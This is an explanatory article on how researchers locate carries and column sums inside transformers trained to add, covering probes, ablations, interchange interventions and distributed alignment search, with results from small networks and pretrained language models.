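# Locating carries and column sums inside transformers that add

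## How column addition works and how a carry can be located inside a network

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have no built-in circuit for adding numbers. They learn to add from examples, and training does not specify which procedure they learn. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such procedures from a network's internal activity. Addition is one of its standard test cases because the intermediate values of a sum are easy to work out. An experimenter can calculate on paper which columns of 147 + 255 carry, then look for those carries inside the network and check whether the answer depends on them. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) use addition as a testbed for this reason in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, but they caution that a trained network may use a valid algorithm other than the one a person would write by hand. The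 schoolbook method is therefore a hypothesis about the network that experiments have to test.

### Column sums, carries and result digits

Count the columns of a sum from the right, beginning with column 0 for the units, so that each digit in column $i$ is worth $10^i$. The numbers that go into the sum are its operands. For $k$ operands, let $n_{j,i}$ stand for the digit of operand $j$ in column $i$. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the method as three formulas, which come to this:

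$$t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} n_{j,i} \qquad s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10 \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The column sum $t_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$ before adding any carry. The carry-in $c_i$ comes from the column to the right, and $c_0 = 0` because the units column has nothing to its right. The result digit $s_i$ is the answer's digit in column $i$.

In 147 + 255, the units give $t_0 = 7 + 5 = 12$, so the answer ends in 2 and a carry of 1 moves left. The tens give $t_1 = 4 + 5 = 9$, and the carry raises this to 10, which leaves a 0 and produces another carry of 1. The hundreds give $t_2 = 1 + 2 = 3$, and the carry raises this to 4, so the answer is 402. Without the carry from the units, the tens digit would have stayed at 9 and the hundreds digit would have been 3.

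A sum of four operands works the same way, but the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the units add up to 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. The tens add up to 28, and the carry makes that 30, so we write 0 and carry 3. The hundreds add up to 6, and the carry makes that 9, so the answer is 901.

Carries of 2 and 3 cannot occur with two operands. The limit follows from the formulas. A column of $k$ digits sums to at most $9k$, and if the carry-in is at most $k-1$, the total is at most $10k-1$, so the carry out is again at most $k-1$. Since the units column starts with a carry-in of 0, the limit holds all the way to the left. Diaconis and Fulman (2009), in *Carries, shuffling, and symmetric functions*, give the same range, 0 to $k-1$, for numbers in any base. (Baeumel and colleagues use $\lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$ instead, which agrees up to ten operands and comes out one too low at eleven,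 where a carry of 9 can push the next column from 99 to 108.)

### Three kinds of column, and cascades

With two operands, the carry-in is 0 or 1, so a column can behave in only three ways. If its digits sum to 8 or less, it never carries, because even with a carry-in the total is at most 9. If they sum to 10 or more, it always carries. If they sum to exactly 9, it carries only if the carry-in is 1, which makes the total 10. Quirke and colleagues label these three cases 0, 1 and U (for uncertain).

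The carry into any column depends on the nearest column to its right that does not sum to 9. The carry is 1 if that column sums to 10 or more, and 0 if it sums to 8 or less or if there is no such column. A carry that travels through one or more columns that sum to 9 is called a cascade. Quirke and colleagues give the example 555 + 448 = 1003, where the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so the units alone determine whether the answer begins with a 1. Changing the last 8 to a 4 makes the answer 999, which changes every digit of the result and leaves it one digit shorter.

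People adding on paper work from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the answer from the left. It must write the first digit before any other, and in the worst case that digit depends on every column of the sum. The model must therefore either work out all the carries internally before it starts writing or rely on a shortcut that is usually right.

A model that takes shortcuts can still do well on random sums, because they require very little lookahead (the number of columns to the right that the model takes into account when it writes a digit). Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less, 45 to 10 or more, and only 10 to exactly 9. For random digits, the column to the right therefore determines the carry 90% of the time, and the two columns to the right determine it 99% of the time. Anyone who wants cascades in the data has to add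 them deliberately.

With more operands, the neighbouring column's digits determine its outgoing carry less often. In the four-operand sum above, the tens digits add up to 28, so the column carries 2 if the carry-in is 0 or 1, and 3 if the carry-in is 2 or 3. The outgoing carry depends on the carry-in whenever the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in three columns in ten with random digits. In general, the share is $(k-1)/10$ for $k$ operands, up to ten. Baeumel and colleagues base their account of why language models fail at such sums on this dependence and on the claim that the models look only one column ahead.

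### What a transformer is made of

A fixed procedure splits text into pieces called tokens before a transformer receives it, and the way it splits numbers matters for arithmetic. Of the three models that Baeumel and colleagues compared, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B use one token per digit, while Llama-3-8B uses three-digit tokens where it can. Gemma therefore writes 402 in three steps, but Llama writes it in one and needs all three digits at once.

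At every token position the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts that add to it. The attention heads fetch information from earlier positions and add it to the vector at the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It contains many simple units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own contribution. (Some authors also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an internal vector.) After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

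In this layout, the two digits of a column sit at different token positions, so an attention head has to bring them together before any other part of the network can combine them. If the model writes one digit per token, any information it needs about the units column must reach the position that produces the first digit of the answer within a single pass through the layers.

### Reading activations and changing them

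The easiest way to look for a carry is with a probe. The experimenter runs the network on many sums, records the activations at one layer and position, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the carry from them. If the probe also predicts the carry on sums it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of sums with three operands, trains separate probes at each layer for the carry-in, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and for the last digit of the column sum. Its probes are small neural networks, while other work uses only linear ones.

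A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline because some carries are more common than others. Diaconis and Fulman report that when two long random numbers are added, carries of 0 and 1 are equally common. With three numbers, the carry is 0 in 1/6 of columns, 1 in 2/3 and 2 in 1/6. In their example of three 50-digit numbers, 40 of the 50 columns have a carry of 1. With three numbers, a probe that always answered 1 would be right about two-thirds of the time without detecting any information about the carry.

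Even perfect accuracy from a linear probe shows only that a linear boundary can recover a variable such as the carry, not that the model uses that boundary to produce its answer (Dalton, 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*). Nonlinear probes have a further problem, because if the activations hold only the digits 7 and 5, a flexible enough probe can learn to add them and report a carry that the network never computed.

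Finding out what the network uses requires interfering with it. An ablation does this by replacing a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a randomly chosen input, and then measuring how performance changes. The choice of replacement matters a good deal. In a model for five-digit sums, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components (counting the same head at two token positions as two) and replaced the rest. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy with averages as replacements and 62% with random samples. With a random set of 48 components, it retained none, so it clearly relies on the selected ones. But an ablation reveals little about what a component computes. For example, removing either a component that supplies the units digits or one that computes the carry from them would spoil the answer to 147 + 255.

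An interchange intervention is more specific. Researchers run the network on a source problem and save some of its activations. They then run it on a base problem, overwrite the same activations with the saved ones, and let the computation continue. Many papers call this activation patching. One advantage over ablation is that the component only takes values that real inputs produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example with a carry. The base is 17 + 25 = 42, where the units produce a carry, and the source is 30 + 47 = 77, where they do not. If the overwritten activations hold only the carry, the network should now answer 32, because it still gets the 2 from 7 + 5 but adds 1 + 2 in the tens without a carry. Since 32 is the answer to neither problem, the network could hardly have copied it from the source.

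Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that come out as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. For a set $D$ of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, N_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = A_{\text{swap}}(b,s) \,\right]$$

where $N_{\text{swap}}$ is the network's output after the swap, $A_{\text{swap}}$ is the output of the algorithm after the same swap of its carry variable, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. As with probes, one has to ask what a useless intervention would score. Mueller and colleagues note that with randomly chosen sources the two carries agree about half the time, and then the correct prediction is that nothing happens. On such pairs, a swap that transfers nothing at all would reach an IIA of about 50%.

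### Searching for the right directions

A swap needs a place, and a carry need not have a neuron to itself. The network may store it as a direction in the residual stream, that is, as a particular mixture of many coordinates, each of which also serves other purposes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden units, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

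$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Swapping p alone should change the answer from false to true. Replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer remains false. If you instead rotate the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the total is about 0.08 and the answer is true. The network therefore does have a variable for p, in the first coordinate of the rotated pair.

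Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, looks for such a rotation automatically. Let $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ be the activation vectors of the two problems at some layer and position, $R$ a rotation, and $P$ the operation that keeps a chosen number of the rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. The swap replaces $h_{\text{base}}$ with

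$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\left( (I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}} \right)$$

The formula rotates both vectors, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The chosen coordinates span a subspace, and DAS adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until swapping this subspace changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay frozen, so the search can only use structure that is already there, although in a very large layer even an untrained network has structure that a search can exploit. The experimenter must choose the layer, the position and usually the number of dimensions, and state in advance what the variable is supposed to do.

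### What counts as finding a carry

An example shows what a successful swap requires. Let the base be 324 + 152 = 476, with no carry into the tens, and the source be 319 + 226 = 545, where the units sum to 15 and carry. If an experimenter transfers some activations from the source to the base, column arithmetic predicts a different answer for each kind of information those activations might contain.

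| What the swap transferred | Tens column of the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 7 + 0 | 476 |
| The carry into the tens | 7 + 1 | 486 |
| The units digits, 9 and 6 | 7 + 1, with a units digit of 5 | 485 |
| The column sum of the tens | 3 + 0 | 436 |
| The finished tens digit | 4 | 446 |
| The whole answer | 4 | 545 |

Only 486 counts as a carry, because the tens digit must rise by exactly one while the 4 and the 6 stay the same. Five of the six outcomes differ from 476, so reporting only that the swap changed the output, or even the tens digit, would not distinguish the carry from the other four.

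Dalton applies this standard to a pretrained language model. Each matched pair has opposite carries into a chosen column, and Dalton picks the pairs so that changing the carry should change that column's digit but not the outgoing carry or any other digit. Because the two carries always differ, a swap that transfers nothing scores zero instead of 50%.

When a carry changes, the other digits should still match the addition algorithm's result, so some of them may have to change too. If the carry into the tens column of 147 + 255 goes from 1 to 0, the tens sum falls from 10 to 9 and no longer produces a carry, so the answer should change from 402 to 392. Two digits must change together, which makes this a harder test than a change in a single column. The swap must also happen early enough, because a model that writes digit by digit produces the 4 before the 0, and a swap made after it writes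 the 4 can't change that digit.

When carries can exceed 1, the size of the shift gives further evidence. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a transformer that multiplies, pairs problems with the same column sum but different carries. If the base's carry is larger than the source's by $\Delta$, the digit $d$ should become $(d - \Delta) \bmod 10$. A swap that merely disturbed the computation would be unlikely to produce that value consistently across different $\Delta$. But the study acknowledges that, with equal column sums, the same shift could occur if the swap moved the column's finished result, carry included. In the pair above, the tens columns have different sums, 7 and 3, so the answers 486 and 446 distinguish moving the carry from moving the finished result.

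*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows that an intervention can change a network's output without locating an intermediate value. The study tests whether Ouro, a language model that applies its layers repeatedly in a loop, uses an intermediate sum $a + b$ on the way to its answer. At one position, swapping the answer's nine-dimensional subspace moved the output to the source's digit in 90% of pairs. Swapping the subspace for $a + b$ did so in 1.7%, slightly less often than a control swap for $a - b$, which the calculation does not need. In another test, an ablation alone changed the digit in about 68% of pairs. Because a network's output is easy to change, an experimenter who accepted any change as success could have reported an intermediate sum based on the 90% result.

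Controls help to rule out the remaining alternatives. Quirke and colleagues also swapped in activations from problems with the same carry, which should have no effect, and compared the results with swaps that toggled the carry. For the base 324 + 152, a suitable source would be 513 + 244, because all its digits are different but its units do not carry either, so the output should stay at 476. A subspace may also hold the digits from which a later layer computes the carry, rather than the carry itself. Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem in a language task, where a subspace that seemed to encode a relation between two words turned out to contain little more than the words' identities. In the addition example, swapping in only a carry would change the output to 486, while swapping in units digits that sum to 15 would change it to 485. An experiment that checked only the tens digit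 would miss this difference.

A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. The carry may be stored at another layer, across several tokens, or in a form that no rotation can isolate. Dalton adds that the model may have no variable corresponding to the schoolbook carry.

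## One- and two-layer transformers that learn to carry

Two early studies looked for carries in transformers small enough to examine head by head. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, worked mainly with two-layer transformers and three-digit sums. Both studies removed parts of the network and checked which digits went wrong, but neither swapped activations between problems.

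### One layer and three subtasks

Quirke and Barez trained a network with three attention heads and one MLP. It reads a sum such as 12345+67890= with one token per digit and writes a six-digit answer from the left, starting with a 0 if the result has only five digits. The network was trained on fewer than two million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it can't have memorised the answers. The training data contained extra sums with cascading carries.

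The analysis starts from what any correct method has to work out about a single column. There are three such subtasks:

- Base Add: the last digit of the column sum, $t_i \bmod 10$.
- Make Carry 1: whether the column carries by itself, $t_i \ge 10$.
- Make Sum 9: whether the column sum is exactly 9.

Two more subtasks combine columns. Use Carry 1 adds a carry from the column on the right, and Use Sum 9 passes a carry through a column that sums to 9. Put together, they give this rule for the digit in column $i$:

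$$s_i = (t_i + u_i) \bmod 10$$

where $u_i = 1$ if $t_{i-1} \ge 10$, or if $t_{i-1} = 9$ and $t_{i-2} \ge 10$, and $u_i = 0$ otherwise. The rule uses $u_i$ in place of the true carry-in $c_i$. The two agree unless the carry has to cross two or more columns that sum to 9.

The first evidence for this account came from attention patterns, which show how strongly each head attends to each earlier token. From the "=" token onwards, the heads attend to pairs of digits and move one column to the right at each step, which appears on a plot as two staircases, one for each operand. When the network is about to output the thousands digit, one head attends to column 3, another to column 2 and the last to column 1. According to Quirke and Barez, the head on column 3 supplies the Base Add digit, the head on column 2 supplies one of three results (a carry, a sum of 9 or neither), and the head on column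 1 indicates whether that column carries. These outputs can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways, and they propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. They say they have not tested this last claim, and argue only that the MLP is large enough to hold 60 entries.

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what it computes from them. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from those tokens, and averaging alone doesn't determine whether two digits sum to 10 or more. The MLP may therefore do more of the carry calculation than this account suggests. Kruthoff found similar staircases in one-layer networks and interpreted them more cautiously. In that interpretation, the heads add the vectors of the two digits, which gives different results for 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, and the rest of the network has to correct for the difference.

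Ablations gave some support for the division of labour between the heads. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the correct digit a high probability. On sums without carries, replacing the Base Add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. For the thousands digit, the head that reads column 2 mattered less than the Base Add head, and the head that reads column 1 mattered very little. This order is expected because column 1 affects the thousands digit only when column 2 sums to 9. But the order would be the same if these two heads only passed on the digits of columns 2 and 1 and the MLP computed the carry.

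Quirke and Barez chose three heads because that gave the cleanest patterns. Networks with two or four heads also learned the task, but in the two-head network a single head read several pairs of digits, and in the four-head network two heads read the same pairs. A network therefore doesn't need one head for each subtask to add.

### The order of the digits

To find out when the network computes each digit, Quirke and Barez zeroed its activations at one token position at a time and ran it on about 160 test questions. Zeroing the "=" position made only the first digit of the answer wrong in 47 questions, and zeroing the next position made only the second digit wrong in 97. At every position, the most common error was to get only the next digit wrong, and it was more than six times as common as any other. The network works from left to right and computes each digit just before writing it.

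In a one-layer network, this is the only possible order. What the layer computes at one position affects only the output at that position, because there is no second layer to move the result elsewhere. The network therefore can't compute a carry at one step and use it at a later one, except through the digits it has already written. It has to recalculate each carry from the operands.

A later failure to improve the one-layer network fits this explanation. Quirke and colleagues replaced the "=" sign with the word "equals", which gave the network several more steps between the end of the question and the start of the answer, but the loss did not improve. Adding more cascades to the training data sped up training but did not lower the loss. Adding a fourth or fifth head did not lower it either. The smallest network that solved the problem had two layers with three heads each. According to Quirke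 and colleagues, it works out whether each column never carries, always carries or carries only if it receives a carry.

The procedure varies by digit. The units need no carry, so the network learned them fastest. In the other columns, loss fell sooner on digits without a carry than on digits with one, which suggests that the network learns the digit sum first and the carry afterwards. The two leading digits use a different method, which Quirke and Barez did not work out. They observed only that all three heads are active at the "=" sign, more heads than the rule for the middle digits requires, and that the ten-thousands digit trains faster than its neighbours.

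### Why 555 + 446 goes wrong

In 555 + 446, the units sum to 11 and the other two columns each sum to 9, so a carry has to pass from the units all the way to the thousands. A rule that adds 1 to a column only when the column to its right sums to 10 or more correctly adds 1 to the tens. It adds nothing to the hundreds or thousands, because the tens and hundreds each sum to only 9, so it gives 0901 instead of 1001. The rule with Use Sum 9 uses the two columns to the right, so it also gets the hundreds digit right, but not the thousands digit.

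| Column | Column sum | One-column rule | Two-column rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The published descriptions differ on which of these rules the one-layer network follows. According to the 2023 paper, the network handles 45 + 55, where the carry crosses one column that sums to 9, but not 445 + 555, where it crosses two. The paper's pseudocode uses the two-column rule, which would give 0001 for 555 + 446. Quirke and colleagues also first described the network with a formula that checks two columns. A later revision of their paper describes only the digit sum and the single-column carry, and gives the network's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901.

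The network's accuracy can help decide between them. Quirke and Barez report a final average loss of about 0.01 for five digits, and Quirke and colleagues put the accuracy at about 99%. With random digits, a carry crosses at least one column that sums to 9 in 17.4% of five-digit sums, and at least two in 1.35%. A network that followed the one-column rule perfectly would answer 82.6% of random sums correctly, and one that followed the two-column rule would answer 98.65%. If the 99% refers to complete answers to random sums, the network must handle most carries that cross a single such column, as the 2023 paper claims. It could still answer 0901 to some questions, because the paper also says the network implements Use Sum 9 only partially.

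The longest cascade in a five-digit sum starts with a carry from the units and passes through four columns whose digits each sum to 9. It occurs in 0.0045% of random sums, or about one in 22,000, though Quirke and colleagues give 0.002%. A test on a thousand random sums would probably contain none.

The training curves are weaker evidence. Quirke and Barez found that the loss was much noisier on sums needing Use Sum 9 than on other sums, and attributed this to the longer cascades. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, saw the same noise in another one-layer network. They attribute it to the attention pattern, because each head concentrates on three neighbouring columns, too few for a long cascade. But they trained on batches of 64 sums with random digits, and on average fewer than one sum in such a batch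 has a carry that crosses two columns that sum to 9. A loss measured on so few examples would be noisy whatever the network had learned. Their result is also only partly independent, because they used nearly the same subtasks as Quirke and Barez and, like them, chose the number of heads that separated the subtasks most clearly.

### Two layers in an encoder

Kruthoff used a different kind of transformer, an encoder, for most of the experiments. Every position in an encoder can attend to every other position, including those to its right. The input ends with three "=" signs, and the network outputs one digit of the answer at each, all at the same time. It therefore doesn't have to produce the hundreds digit before the tens digit, although it still has to work out the carry between them.

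The data consisted of all 500,500 pairs of numbers that add up to less than 1,000, so the hundreds column never carries. Kruthoff trained the networks on 30% of the pairs and repeated the training from six random starting points. One-layer networks did not reach perfect accuracy, but two-layer networks with two heads per layer did in all six runs.

In the first layer, each digit's position attends to the digit in the same column of the other operand. The attention head copies that digit's vector into the residual stream, where it is added to the vector of the position's own digit. When Kruthoff removed the path that passes the original vector around the attention, average accuracy fell to 13%. Kruthoff also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After the first layer, one direction separated columns that sum to 10 or more from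 the rest, and another distinguished columns that sum to exactly 9.

The second layer's attention heads move information about the digit's own column and the column to its right to the position that will output the digit. Afterwards, the vectors fall into groups according to whether the digit needs a carry. One of the two heads was always more important. Kruthoff calls it the decision head because removing it made this grouping disappear and caused the model to carry when it shouldn't. The final MLP adds the carry.

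The evidence for the last two steps comes from ablations in which Kruthoff set the output of the decision head or the final MLP to zero. The table gives the share of correct digits after each ablation, averaged over the six runs.

| Columns that carry | Digit checked | Carry due? | Correct without the decision head | Correct without the final MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hundreds | No | 52% | 90% |
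| None | Tens | No | 31% | 95% |
| Tens | Hundreds | Yes | 100% | 14% |
| Tens | Tens | No | 49% | 99% |
| Units | Hundreds | No | 58% | 89% |
| Units | Tens | Yes | 100% | 10% |
| Units and tens | Hundreds | Yes | 100% | 14% |
| Units and tens | Tens | Yes | 100% | 1% |
| Units, through a tens column of 9 | Hundreds | Yes | 100% | 12% |
| Units, through a tens column of 9 | Tens | Yes | 100% | 0% |

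Almost every error in the table is off by exactly one. Without the final MLP, the network leaves out most of the carries but still adds the digits of each column correctly. Its usual answer to 147 + 255 would be 392 instead of 402. These off-by-one errors are stronger evidence that the MLP is involved in carrying than a general drop in accuracy would be, because damage to the digit sums would have produced errors of other sizes.

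Without the decision head, the network adds every carry that is due, but it also adds many that are not. The averages cover runs that differ widely, with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points on the affected digits. The result shows that the network needs this head to avoid adding a carry when none is due. It doesn't show whether the head passes on the carry decision itself or the column sum from which the MLP computes that decision. It also doesn't show how a carry propagates through a column that sums to 9, because the network still gets those sums right without the head, as it does whenever a carry is due.

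### The neurons that add the carry

To find out whether the whole MLP takes part in carrying, Kruthoff then selected the neurons that were more active on sums that need a carry than on sums that don't. In one of the two-layer networks, about 86 of the 128 neurons met this criterion. Zeroing them removed the carry completely. All the digits that needed a carry, and only those, came out wrong, and adding 1 to each by hand corrected them.

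Ablating the 86 neurons gives a cleaner result than removing the whole MLP, which also damaged up to about a tenth of the digits that needed no carry. The remaining 42 or so neurons evidently do something else. But 86 neurons are two-thirds of the layer, so the carry is not confined to a small part of it. The neurons were selected using information about which sums carry, so ablating 86 randomly chosen neurons would be a useful comparison.

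Kruthoff also compared vectors for sums with the same result digit before and after the MLP. If the MLP adds the carry, a 4 that comes from 3 plus a carry should end up close to a 4 that needs no carry. The spread of similarities between such vectors shrank to 0.42 of its earlier size for the hundreds, 0.13 for the tens and 0.28 for the units. But the units never receive a carry, and their spread shrank more than the spread for the hundreds, so some of this effect must have another cause.

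The same selection worked less well in some other networks. With an MLP of 512 neurons, zeroing about 282 of them left every digit without a carry correct and reduced accuracy on digits with a carry to between 3% and 23%. When Kruthoff trained on only 10% of the data, removing about 64 selected neurons in some runs still left 57% of the digits with a carry correct. One of these networks also moved the information from the neighbouring column in its first layer instead of its second, so networks of the same size can perform this step in different layers.

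### What removal can establish

Both studies used ablation. Quirke and Barez mostly measured how much the loss rose, which shows that a head matters for certain sums but not what it contributes. Kruthoff checked whether the wrong digit was off by one and whether it was wrong only where a carry was due. This makes the role of the final MLP the best-supported claim in either study.

Zeroing neurons can only remove a carry, though. It doesn't show whether the same neurons would add a carry to a sum that doesn't need one, or whether they hold only the carry or also the column sum or the finished digit. Replacing the 86 activations in 324 + 152 with those from 319 + 226 would test both, since the answer would change from 476 to 486 only if the activations transferred a carry and nothing else.

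Other claims are not supported by such precise interventions. The clustering of activations is the main evidence that the encoder's first layer sorts columns into those below 10, those equal to 9 and those of 10 or more. Such clusters have the same weakness as a successful probe. In the one-layer network, the attention patterns show which columns the heads read, but they do not establish that one head outputs a carry and another a three-way result.

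### More layers, generated answers and longer sums

In three-layer models, Kruthoff again found that the final MLP adds most carries, but found no single head that determines whether to carry. Removing the final MLP reduced most digits that needed a carry to between 15% and 21% correct. But the tens digit stayed at 99% in sums where the carry crosses the tens column, so another part of the network must have added that carry. Removing individual heads from the last two layers had no significant effect. In some runs, the earlier pattern of unwanted carries returned only after Kruthoff removed all of the second layer's attention and one head from the third.

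A decoder, the type of transformer behind most language models, writes one digit at a time and can read only what comes before each position. Kruthoff trained a two-layer decoder on the same sums and again found a head that supplies information about the neighbouring column, along with roughly 92 carry neurons. With those neurons removed, the model still got every digit right when there was no carry. When there was a carry, it got 27% of the hundreds digits and at most 16% of the tens digits right, so the separation is less complete than in the encoder.

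The four-digit experiment is the most relevant to 555 + 446, because a carry can cross two columns that each add up to 9. A two-layer encoder reached perfect accuracy on a dataset of about 50 million sums that included such cases. Removing its final MLP made every digit that needed a carry exactly one too low. This was a single run, but it shows two layers are enough for the kind of sum on which the one-layer decoder failed. The extra layer may not explain the whole difference, because an encoder doesn't have to write its answer from left to right.

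Networks trained on three-digit sums got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 three-digit training examples raised the accuracy on six digits to 93%. Kruthoff concludes that the resulting network uses the same algorithm, and its attention patterns do form staircases six columns long. But removing the final MLP damaged most sums while sparing carries in the three leftmost columns, and a head in the first layer seemed important for those carries. The network therefore no longer used one MLP to add every carry.

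### Three 7B language models

Kruthoff also looked for the same structure in three pretrained language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Alpaca, an instruction-following model; Llemma, a mathematics model; and Zephyr, a chat model. On 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, Alpaca answered 33% correctly, Llemma 87% and Zephyr 85%. Carrying mistakes accounted for 64% of Llemma's errors and 74% of Zephyr's. In one example, Alpaca gave 7519 for 5542 + 2067. The correct answer is 7609, so the tens digit includes a carry it shouldn't and the hundreds digit is missing one.

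All three models have many heads with at least a partial staircase pattern, from 164 in Alpaca to 239 in Zephyr. Kruthoff took the eight heads that showed it most often in each model and removed them in pairs until accuracy fell. Removing the most important pair reduced Alpaca's accuracy from 33% to 17% and Llemma's from 87% to 30%. In Zephyr, removing either of two pairs reduced accuracy from 85% to about 35%. The models still answered in the usual form, so the ablation had not stopped them from responding. But the figures cover complete answers and don't separate digits with a carry from digits without one. Removing heads that bring together the digits of a column would cause the same drop even if those heads had nothing to do with carrying.

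The evidence for the carry itself comes from clusters in the residual stream. In Llemma, activations from about layer 15 onwards separate columns that reach 10 from those that don't, and at layer 25 the vectors for the third output position separate by whether that digit needs a carry. Zephyr shows similar features. In Alpaca, the leading direction at the final layer corresponds to whether the first digit it writes needed a carry. Kruthoff describes this evidence as suggestive, and did not test whether changing these directions changes the answer by one, as happened in the small networks.

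## Searching pretrained models for a carry variable in two-digit addition

Clusters like those in Llemma and Zephyr are evidence of a carry only if swapping the activations changes the answer. MIB, the benchmark that supplied the example of a swap that should change the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32, runs this kind of test. In one of its two tracks, researchers propose where a language model represents a variable from a hypothesised algorithm, and the benchmark scores the proposal by interchange intervention accuracy. The carry into the tens column is one of these variables, and none of the benchmark's original methods produced convincing evidence of it.

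### The algorithm and its test pairs

Mueller and colleagues test whether pretrained models add two-digit numbers by the schoolbook method. Their variable $X_{\text{Carry}}$ is the carry into the tens, $c_1$, which is 1 if the units digits sum to at least 10 and 0 otherwise. (Their main text has "greater than 10", but an appendix gives the correct rule.) The carry doesn't affect the units digit of the answer, and the rest of the answer is $t_1 + c_1$, where $t_1$ is the sum of the tens digits. A swap that affects only the carry must therefore raise the answer by 10, lower it by 10 or leave it unchanged.

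The sums come from all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers and are phrased in six ways, such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". The dataset has 34,400 sums for training and two test sets of 1,000, one of them private. Mueller and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 8B, which answered 96% of the public test sums correctly, and Gemma-2 2B, which answered 65%. They discarded every pair of sums in which the model got either one wrong. Llama writes the whole answer as one token, while Gemma writes it digit by digit. In both models, the researchers searched every layer at the last token of the second operand and the last token of the prompt.

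Half of the source problems are random. The other half relate to the carry, but the published descriptions conflict. The main text describes them as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, does change the carry, because the units digits add up to 12 in the first sum and 2 in the second. An appendix correctly describes them as introducing a carry where the base problem has none and removing it where the base has one.

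Such pairs look like the ideal test, but they have a weakness, which shows up when you work out what different swaps would produce.

| Base | Source | Only the carry moves | Nothing moves | The whole answer moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 92 | 82 |
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 42 + 29 = 71 | 91 | 91 | 71 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 42 | 77 |

For 17 + 75, copying the source's answer gives the same 82 as swapping the carry. The two sums have the same tens digits and their answers have the same units digit, so 92 and 82 differ only because of the carry. Another benchmark example, 27 + 64 with 21 + 60, has the same flaw, since both interventions give 81. With 42 + 29 as the source, both sums carry, so a swap that does nothing passes. Only 17 + 25 with 30 + 47 gives different results for doing nothing, swapping the carry and copying the answer. Random sources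 produce such pairs about half the time.

These cases show roughly what a useless method would score on the even mix of sources. A swap that does nothing fails on all the carry-changing pairs and passes on about half of the random ones, so it scores about 25%. If all the carry-changing pairs resemble the two published examples, a swap that copies the answer passes on all of them and almost none of the random ones, and scores about 50%.

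Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem on the carry-changing pairs, where swaps at Llama's last token appeared to locate the carry in the middle layers. They concluded that the swaps had probably moved the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in these pairs. They report a "total failure" on random sources, where the carry and the tens digit vary independently.

### What five kinds of swap achieved

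The simplest method in the benchmark replaces the whole activation vector at one layer and position. Three others learn a mask that selects which parts of the vector to replace. The parts are single coordinates in one method, principal components in another, and sparse autoencoder features in the third. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The fifth method, DAS, here searches for a 16-dimensional subspace. The figures below are interchange intervention accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

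| What the swap replaces | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected coordinates | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| DAS subspace | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

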